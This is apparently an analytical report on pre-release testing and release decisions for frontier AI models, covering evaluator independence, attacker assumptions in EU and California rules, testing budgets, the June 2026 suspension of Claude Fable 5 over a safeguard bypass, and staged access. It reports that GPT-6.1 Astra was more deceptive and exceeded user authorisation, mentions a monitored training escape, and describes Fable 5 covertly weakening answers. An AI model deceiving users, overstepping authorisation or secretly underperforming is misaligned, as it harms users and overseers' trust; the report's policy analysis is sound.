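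Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the news agency that White House staff had recently asked people at CAISSI to report to them informally. The White House didn't answer specific questions about the centre. Critics fear politicians could soften its findings to please the industry, while others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. Both could happen. A simple safeguard would be to let the centre publish a summary of every test by a fixed date, with only the dangerous details removed, so that a missing or late report would be obvious.

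Anthropic and OpenAI have promoted independent private testing firms, but a developer can limit what such a firm sees or stop working with it. The European Code's rules on access and publication address part of this problem. The Code also defines an independent evaluator as one that doesn't depend financially on the developer. California's SB 813 is less strict because it lets the developer pay the evaluator. A firm that gets most of its income from one developer may be reluctant to upset it, even if its audit fees don't depend on the results.

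### Whether developers must state the attacker

None of these laws or agreements clearly requires a developer to write down which attacker it tested for. The Code comes closest, because it requires testers to match the relevant "misuse actors" in their skill at getting results from a model. A developer can't do that properly without deciding who those actors are. The developer must also tell the AI Office how it elicited the model's abilities, so the office could work out some of its assumptions about the attacker. But the developer could describe its prompts and tools at length without mentioning the attacker's budget or training.

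The Code is much more precise about attackers who try to steal the model than about those who misuse it. Developers must state which thieves their security can stop. The Code describes one such group as roughly ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million. They start with major infrastructure for cyberattacks but no access to the developer. This description covers all of Zhang's six attributes except skill with AI. A developer could describe a misuser in similar detail in one paragraph.

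SB 53 requires a developer to explain its capability thresholds, but not to describe the attackers it assumes. The law refers to "expert-level assistance" with a weapon without specifying who receives it. Four of the twelve frameworks in Zhang's survey described no attacker.

The human oversight condition in California's SB 53 also excludes most of the cyberattackers on record, because they still directed the work themselves. If a model helped a criminal group shut down hospitals while people made the main decisions, the danger wouldn't count as a catastrophic risk under the law, however many people died. A developer could therefore comply without testing for such attackers, though many test for them voluntarily.

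SB 53 is more exact than most company frameworks about risks from information that is already public. It excludes these risks only if the information is available in a similar form from a source other than a foundation model. A developer therefore can't excuse a dangerous answer because a rival's chatbot gives it too. OpenAI's 2021 baseline works in much the same way.

The federal arrangements add little. The August framework is secret, and the known parts of the September accord concern how companies organise and check themselves. The American AI Security Act, as MeriTalk describes it, would have developers hand over information about their safety tests, but not necessarily a description of the attacker they assumed. The NSA could ask for that description during a review, though the public might never see it.

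The easiest improvement would be to add a line to the European report stating the skill, resources and time of the misusers the testers tried to match. The AI Office could then compare developers and ask why one had tested for a lone student and another for a funded team. California could do something similar without passing a new law. Its agency has until 2028 to decide what verification organisations must put in their applications, including their methods, and could ask each organisation to explain how it chooses which attacker to assume in a test.

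## Deciding when to release, and to whom

The European Code gives four weeks as an appropriate length for most tests, but outside testers often get only the time left before launch. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported in July 2026 that some of them now get days instead of weeks. Testers often share one connection to the model, and the developer limits how many requests they can send.

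Suppose a tester wants the model to attempt each of 200 tasks 10 times, and each attempt takes 50 requests. The test needs 100,000 requests. If the developer accepts 2,000 requests an hour and four testers share them equally, the test takes 200 hours, or more than eight days. A tester with only five days has to cut the attempts at each task from ten to six. If the model succeeds in 2% of attempts, the chance of seeing it succeed at a given task falls from about 18% to about 11%, so the model looks safer than it would in the longer test.

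Testers are in a poor position to complain. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that developers give access voluntarily, so testers have to stay on good terms with them. Harder tests also cost more. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, said that building a hacking test on unpublished software flaws would mean buying the flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, in competition with the Russian and North Korean governments. Twenty would cost $1 million to $2 million before anyone ran the test.

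Testing time was already under pressure in April 2025, when The Decoder mentioned reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. Johannes Heidecke, who led the company's preparedness work, said that automation had helped it strike "a good balance". Automation speeds up question sets and searches for jailbreaks, but it can't speed up the lab work in tests where novices grow cells.

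### The case for speed and the case for delay

People who want fast releases point out that defenders need these models too. CNA reports that OpenAI's researchers used GPT-6 Cyber, a model built for security work, to find 81 unknown flaws in Firefox that Mozilla, the browser's maker, rated as high severity. Had OpenAI withheld the model, those flaws would have stayed open to any attacker who found them another way. Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, quote Danny Jenkins, chief executive of the security company ThreatLocker, who thinks that withholding the technology will leave the United States behind because criminals ignore export rules.

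This argument depends on defenders acting faster than attackers. GPT-6 Cyber also helped to write working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. Of these, 588 were previously unknown. Volunteers and companies need time to check and install that many fixes. Defenders therefore gain most if they get a model some weeks before everyone else. This is a reason to give them early access, but not to hurry the public launch.

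Another argument for speed is that real use reveals faults that testers miss. OpenAI (2025) listed "iterative deployment", releasing models in steps and learning from each one, among the foundations of its Preparedness Framework. This works well for faults that are common and do little harm, such as a classifier that blocks chemistry homework, but it is a terrible way to discover that a model can guide someone through making a weapon.

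Developers also worry that a rival will release first. Fortune (2025) reported that in April 2025 OpenAI said it would consider releasing even a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. That makes sense only if the rival's model is as useful to attackers and its safeguards are at least as weak. If the rival's safeguards are good, releasing a poorly protected model with the same abilities adds a lot of danger.

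OpenAI has since become one of the main advocates of delay. In November 2026, it wrote that its new safety requirements slow its releases but let it proceed with greater confidence. It promised in a policy statement to work for international agreement on when development should slow or stop. According to RBC-Ukraine, OpenAI proposed on 30 November that developers be required to prove their safeguards are adequate before passing each new capability threshold, so that cautious companies don't lose out. A company near the front also stands to gain from rules that hold back its rivals, though that doesn't make the argument wrong.

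Delay is most useful when the developer has work to do in the meantime. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that in April 2026 Anthropic thought no existing safeguards were good enough for a public release of its Mythos-class models, but that it released one less than three months later. During that time it built new classifiers, and in the final month before release it doubled the number of people working on cyber safeguards. A company that waits without doing such work mostly gives its rivals time to catch up.

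### Testing a model before there is a launch date

Some evaluators think that even a long testing period just before launch comes too late. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, from January 2025, argues that a powerful model can do harm as soon as it exists. Thieves could steal it, an employee could misuse it in secret, or it could act against its developer's wishes during training. A test in the week before launch can't prevent any of these if they have already happened. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the testing organisation Apollo Research, argued after the Hugging Face break-in that public release is no longer the barrier that matters most. He was thinking mainly of models that cause harm without anyone asking them to.

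METR wants developers to forecast a model's abilities before they train it and to test for dangerous ones before many employees use it. It also wants better security and more openness about how developers make these decisions. But it accepts that testing before release can prevent misuse by outsiders, such as cybercrime, and is probably necessary. Most of the attackers in the threat reports used products on sale, so a test before launch would still happen before they had access.

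Starting outside testing earlier would also help against those attackers, because testers would have more time. A developer could hand over a nearly finished model six weeks before launch, so that testers could build their tools and run the slow experiments. They could then spend the last few days repeating the most worrying tests on the final version, since further training may have changed the model. But more people would have access to a powerful model before its safeguards were ready. OpenAI recognised this risk when it prepared outside tests of Astra, and planned to give its testing partners security measures along with the model, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

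### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. In its launch post, Anthropic said it wanted to do so "both safely and quickly". When a classifier detected a request about hacking, or almost any request about biology or chemistry, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. The classifiers also blocked harmless requests, but rather than spend more weeks training them to tell the difference, Anthropic chose to launch first and reduce the false alarms later.

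Testers had spent thousands of hours attacking these safeguards before the launch. Participants in a bug bounty found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours, which by the earlier formula suggests that people like them would need at least 330 hours on average to find one. The UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in what Anthropic called a "brief initial testing window". Anthropic released the model before the institute had completed a universal jailbreak, so nobody knows how many more days its experts would have needed.

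By 11 June, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, had found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software flaws despite its safeguards. Amazon told Anthropic about the bypass. Herrera and Nolan report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned it to White House officials that day, during a call about something else. The officials referred him to the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also called the administration.

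At 1 p.m. the next day, according to a source at Anthropic, the government gave the company 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards. At 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received an order to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including those it employed. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that obeying the order meant disabling both models for everyone. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality. Fable 5 was offline by about 10 p.m., three days after its launch.

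Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) noted in June that the government had not published the order. The Commerce Department probably relied on a 2018 law that lets it tell a company privately that an export needs a licence. It often uses this power for chip sales to particular Chinese buyers, but it had never used it to keep a product from all foreigners.

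### How serious the bypass was

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), Sacks considers a bypass that lets people operate a cyberweapon serious almost by definition. Anthropic replied that the government had given it no details of the threat and that the bypass revealed only minor flaws. The two accounts may be compatible, since a company that has seen only minor flaws is likely to refuse to withdraw its model.

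Anthropic later tested its claim, and its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that three less capable models, including one from OpenAI and one open-weight model, could find the same flaws. Anthropic's first statement had not mentioned that, in one case, Fable 5 also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. All eight other models Anthropic tried, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, a security specialist, who told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders normally ask.

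Anthropic and the officials disagreed partly because Anthropic judged the bypass by the answers it had produced, while the officials worried about what else the safeguards were holding back. An official told Axios that other companies' models were not a national security threat because they were less capable than Mythos. On that view, the bypass could be dangerous even if a weaker model gave the same answers, because the same technique might have got something from Fable 5 that no weaker model could provide.

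A week-long test could have settled the dispute between Anthropic and the government. The people who found the bypass would have tried to use it on tasks that only a Mythos-class model can complete, and their success or failure would have shown whether the government or Anthropic was right. No such result is public. Anthropic says the technique exposed no ability unique to Mythos, and that the government's own CAISI found both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. The public knows CAISI's opinion only from Anthropic, but it makes the company's account more convincing than the government's.

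The administration may also have had other reasons. Herrera and Nolan, citing The Washington Post, report that Anthropic had given the stronger Mythos model to more organisations than officials had approved, including a South Korean telecoms company that the officials suspected of links to China, and that the National Security Agency was already pushing for export controls before Fable 5 came out. Anthropic was also in court with the Pentagon over military uses of its models. Sacks denied that earlier disputes played a part.

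Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. The government approved Mythos 5 for some American organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day. If Anthropic was right about the bypass, the new classifier makes the product slightly worse in order to block answers that customers can get from a weaker model.

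With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, Anthropic has begun to draft a common way of rating jailbreaks. It proposes four criteria:

- how far the jailbreak takes the user beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it works for
- how little effort it takes to turn it into an attack
- how easy it is to find or obtain

The draft doesn't explain how to combine the scores, and the choice of method could change the result. Amazon's technique gave users nothing new, according to Anthropic's tests, and it was narrow, but it was also simple and soon became famous. With each factor scored from 0 to 3, it might get 0, 1, 3 and 3. Adding these gives 7 out of 12, which sounds moderately serious, while multiplying them gives zero. Multiplying seems better, because an attacker gains nothing from an easy way to get answers that are already available elsewhere.

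Anthropic accepts that a government should be able to block an unsafe release, but wants a legal process with clear rules. It also argued that nobody could release anything if the government recalled every model with a narrow jailbreak. This is probably true because testers keep finding narrow jailbreaks in every company's products. One person familiar with the events told Axios that the order had created a de facto licensing system. A developer can't plan for such a system without knowing what would make it lose its licence. A source close to Anthropic said that the company had told the government about the launch several times beforehand and that nobody objected.

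### OpenAI's pauses and the model it held back

OpenAI paused work several times in the summer of 2026 without being ordered to. On 7 August, while Astra's cyber rating was still uncertain, it paused any work on the model that didn't meet its new security requirements. Later that month, it disclosed a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning meant to prepare models for release, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, said the work would wait "as long as it takes" to meet the requirements, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*.

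OpenAI's monitoring caught the September escape quickly, but the company took about two and a half hours to stop the training run, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. OpenAI then halted training and testing of its most capable models, along with any work in which those models used tools. IT之家 reports that the halt lasted 11 days.

Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that OpenAI separately decided to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The company's own tests found that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes went beyond what a user had authorised. It also gave up on difficult tasks less often than earlier models. A model that keeps going is more useful, but it is also more likely to go around an obstacle that somebody put there on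 purpose. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, called this a trade-off.

These decisions were mostly about models acting without permission, not misuse by customers. They show that a large developer can hold a model back when its tests go badly, even with competitors close behind. OpenAI probably lost little by waiting, since GPT-6 Astra was already on sale and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 in November. It could also keep working on the newer model, as Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* explains. A company with investors to satisfy and no other strong product would find the same decision much harder. It is also unclear whether OpenAI would hold back a well-behaved model because a malicious customer might misuse it, when it could add classifiers or restrict access instead.

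### When a week of extra testing pays for itself

Fable 5 was unavailable for about 18 days, which gives a rough idea of what a missed flaw can cost a developer. Assume that every missed flaw leads to a suspension of that length, and that a day's delay before launch costs as much as a day offline afterwards. A week of extra testing then pays for itself if

*p* × 18 > 7

Here *p* is the chance that the extra week lets the developer find and fix a flaw that would otherwise cause a suspension. The break-even value is 7 ÷ 18, or about 39%.

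That threshold is hard to meet. If there is a 50% chance that the model has such a flaw and a 60% chance that testers would find it in a week, *p* is only 30%, and the developer loses more days than it saves. Testers had already spent thousands of hours on Fable 5, so they would probably have had a much smaller chance of finding anything important in one more week.

The assumptions matter a lot, though. A day offline may do more harm than a day's delay, because customers who have built a product on a model suffer more from losing it overnight than from waiting a week for it. But most jailbreaks never lead to a suspension, because the developer fixes them while the model stays on sale.

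The calculation also leaves out harm to other people. Suppose a model earns $10 million a day, and each missed flaw has a one in 1,000 chance of contributing to an attack that does $500 billion of damage, which is within the range OpenAI calls severe. The average harm per missed flaw is then $500 million, or 50 days of sales. Delay can harm other people too, if defenders have to wait for a model that would help them fix their software. With both included, extra testing is worthwhile if

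*p* × (*L* + *H*) > *T* + *D*

All four quantities are measured in days of the developer's sales. *L* is the developer's average loss from a missed flaw, and *H* is the average harm to others. *T* is the developer's loss from the delay, and *D* is the defenders' loss from it.

| Assumptions | Calculation | Break-even chance of catching a flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Every missed flaw costs 18 days offline | 7 ÷ 18 | 39% |
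| As above, but a day offline costs twice as much as a day's delay | 7 ÷ 36 | 19% |
| Only one missed flaw in ten leads to 18 days offline | 7 ÷ 1.8 | Over 100%, so the week never pays |
| As in the row above, plus average harm to others worth 50 days of sales | 7 ÷ 51.8 | 14% |
| As in the row above, plus a loss to defenders worth 7 days of sales | 14 ÷ 51.8 | 27% |

The third row is probably closest to a developer's commercial position, and in that row extra testing is never worth a delay. A developer that considers only its own lost sales will test too little, because other people bear most of the harm from a missed flaw. The one in 1,000 figure is invented, and the answer depends heavily on it. At one in 100, the break-even in the last row falls to about 3%, and at one in 10,000 it rises above 100%.

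An extra week of testing might not have saved Fable 5. Even if testers had found the bypass, Anthropic might have launched on schedule, since it considered the bypass minor when Amazon reported it. Agreeing with the government beforehand on which jailbreaks are serious could have prevented more lost days than further testing.

### Releasing a model to some people first

A developer can give some people access to a model without giving it to everyone. In a staged release, the developer starts with a few users and adds more as it learns how they use the model. With vetted access, it checks who users are and what they want to do, and gives approved users a version with fewer restrictions. Both let defenders start using the model early, while the public gets a version with stronger safeguards or gets access later.

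In April 2026, Anthropic first gave Mythos Preview to 12 partners, in a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could fix flaws in important software. In June, it split one underlying model into several products. Fable 5 had cyber, biology and chemistry safeguards. Mythos 5 had no cyber safeguards, and only Glasswing partners could use it. Anthropic also planned a version for selected biologists, with cyber safeguards but no biology or chemistry ones.

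OpenAI did something similar in November with GPT-6 Cyber, which it rated Critical in cybersecurity. It first gave the model to selected customers of Daybreak Red, its programme for authorised security work such as testing a company's defences by attacking them. Other approved customers would get it over the following weeks, CNA reports. On the day of the first release, OpenAI also gave all approved customers access to GPT-5.6 Cyber, an older, weaker model that it already knew well.

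Each version rests on different assumptions about its users.

| Version | What the developer assumes about users | How the arrangement can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, for the public | Some are malicious, but the safeguards will stop them | Somebody finds a serious jailbreak, or the safeguards block honest users |
| The planned version for biologists | They are genuine researchers with a harmless purpose | A trained researcher means harm, or good researchers outside the programme can't get in |
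| Mythos 5, for Glasswing partners | They are defenders who control who uses their accounts | Somebody steals or shares an account, or a partner is less trustworthy than it seemed |
| GPT-6 Cyber, for approved customers | They attack only systems they have permission to test | A customer goes beyond that permission, or an attacker poses as a security company |

### Stolen accounts

Even after a developer vets an account's owner, someone else may gain access to the account. Tom's Hardware reports that in April 2026, outsiders used information from a data breach to access Anthropic's restricted Mythos model. Intruders like these can use a powerful model without a jailbreak, because the developer has already removed the safeguards for the account's owner.

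The danger grows with the number of partners. According to Herrera and Nolan, Glasswing started with 12 organisations, added about 40, and then planned for another 111. Anthropic later told officials of about 50 more, which would bring the total to about 213. If each organisation has 50 accounts, and each account has a 0.1% chance of being stolen in a year, the chance of at least one theft in a year is about 45% with 12 organisations. With 213, Anthropic should expect about 11 thefts a year.

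Developers can reduce this risk by requiring a physical security key to log in, or by letting partners use the model only from their own networks. They can also watch for changes in behaviour, such as a bank's account starting to look for flaws in hospital software. Anthropic now keeps all traffic on its Mythos-class models for 30 days, which should help it trace a stolen account. Vetting still works best against novices and ordinary criminals, who would struggle to pose as an approved company, but a government's spies have the patience to set up a real company or recruit someone who already has access.

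### Researchers left outside

When a developer limits its best model to people it has approved, it excludes many who would use it well. A student who looks for flaws in open-source software on weekends may not have the lawyers and security certificates that large companies have. However, attackers can also pose as such students.

Anthropic made this worse by having Fable 5 give deliberately weaker help, without telling users, when it detected requests about building advanced AI models. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. According to *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026), researchers objected within hours, and the company apologised and agreed to make the limits visible. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the policy "anti-science". Behnam Neyshabur, a former Anthropic researcher, complained that people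 who use AI to study cancer or Alzheimer's disease would lose out too.

Hidden limits on a model have no clear advantage that justifies them. An attacker may waste some time on poor answers before noticing, but so will an honest researcher, who might publish a wrong result. Hidden limits can also spoil safety tests, because an outside tester who doesn't know about them will record the model's weak answers as its real ability. An open refusal delays the researcher by an afternoon at most, and the researcher can appeal it.

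The exclusion of biologists is harder to judge. Anthropic redirected most of their requests to a weaker model because Mythos-class models had become good enough at real research to help well-resourced attackers. A small programme for vetted biologists restores some of the benefit, but its first members will probably come from well-known institutions. Developers could let a university or professional body vouch for people who work alone. They could also publish how many applicants they reject and how long a decision takes.

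### Checking nationality

The June order would have required Anthropic to sort users by nationality, which almost no consumer software does. Under American export rules, letting a foreigner use controlled technology counts as exporting it, even if that person lives in California. A company can at least estimate a user's location, but that is not enough to comply. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advises developers and their customers to consider whether they need internal controls on users' nationality.

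Asking every user for a passport could be expensive. Anthropic said the recall affected a model available to hundreds of millions of people, and checking 200 million users at $1 each would cost $200 million. The company would then hold a huge collection of identity documents that thieves might steal. The check would also miss people who use the model through another company's app or borrow an American friend's account.

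Nationality is a poor guide to intent. The order shut out security teams in allied countries and foreign engineers at American companies, but it would have let in American criminals. If the concern is a particular foreign government, thoroughly checking the few thousand users of the least restricted version makes more sense than superficially checking the whole public. The developer would need to know whom those users work for and which systems they have permission to attack, as well as their nationality.

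### Deciding when to let more people in

In a staged release, the developer has to decide how much trouble-free use is enough to move to the next stage. A month without trouble among a few users is weaker evidence than it seems. If 600 accounts go a month without misuse, the true misuse rate could still be as high as about 0.5% a month, with 95% confidence (3 ÷ 600). At that rate, 10,000 accounts would produce about 50 cases a month.

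The estimate also assumes that the developer would notice misuse and that later users will be as honest as the first ones. The second assumption is almost certainly wrong, because developers start with the people they trust most. A trial with 12 large companies can show how often the classifiers interfere with legitimate work or whether the model crashes, but not how many criminals will sign up once anyone can open an account. So even if the earlier stages went well, a developer needs to test the public version's safeguards against testers acting as criminals before opening the model to the public.
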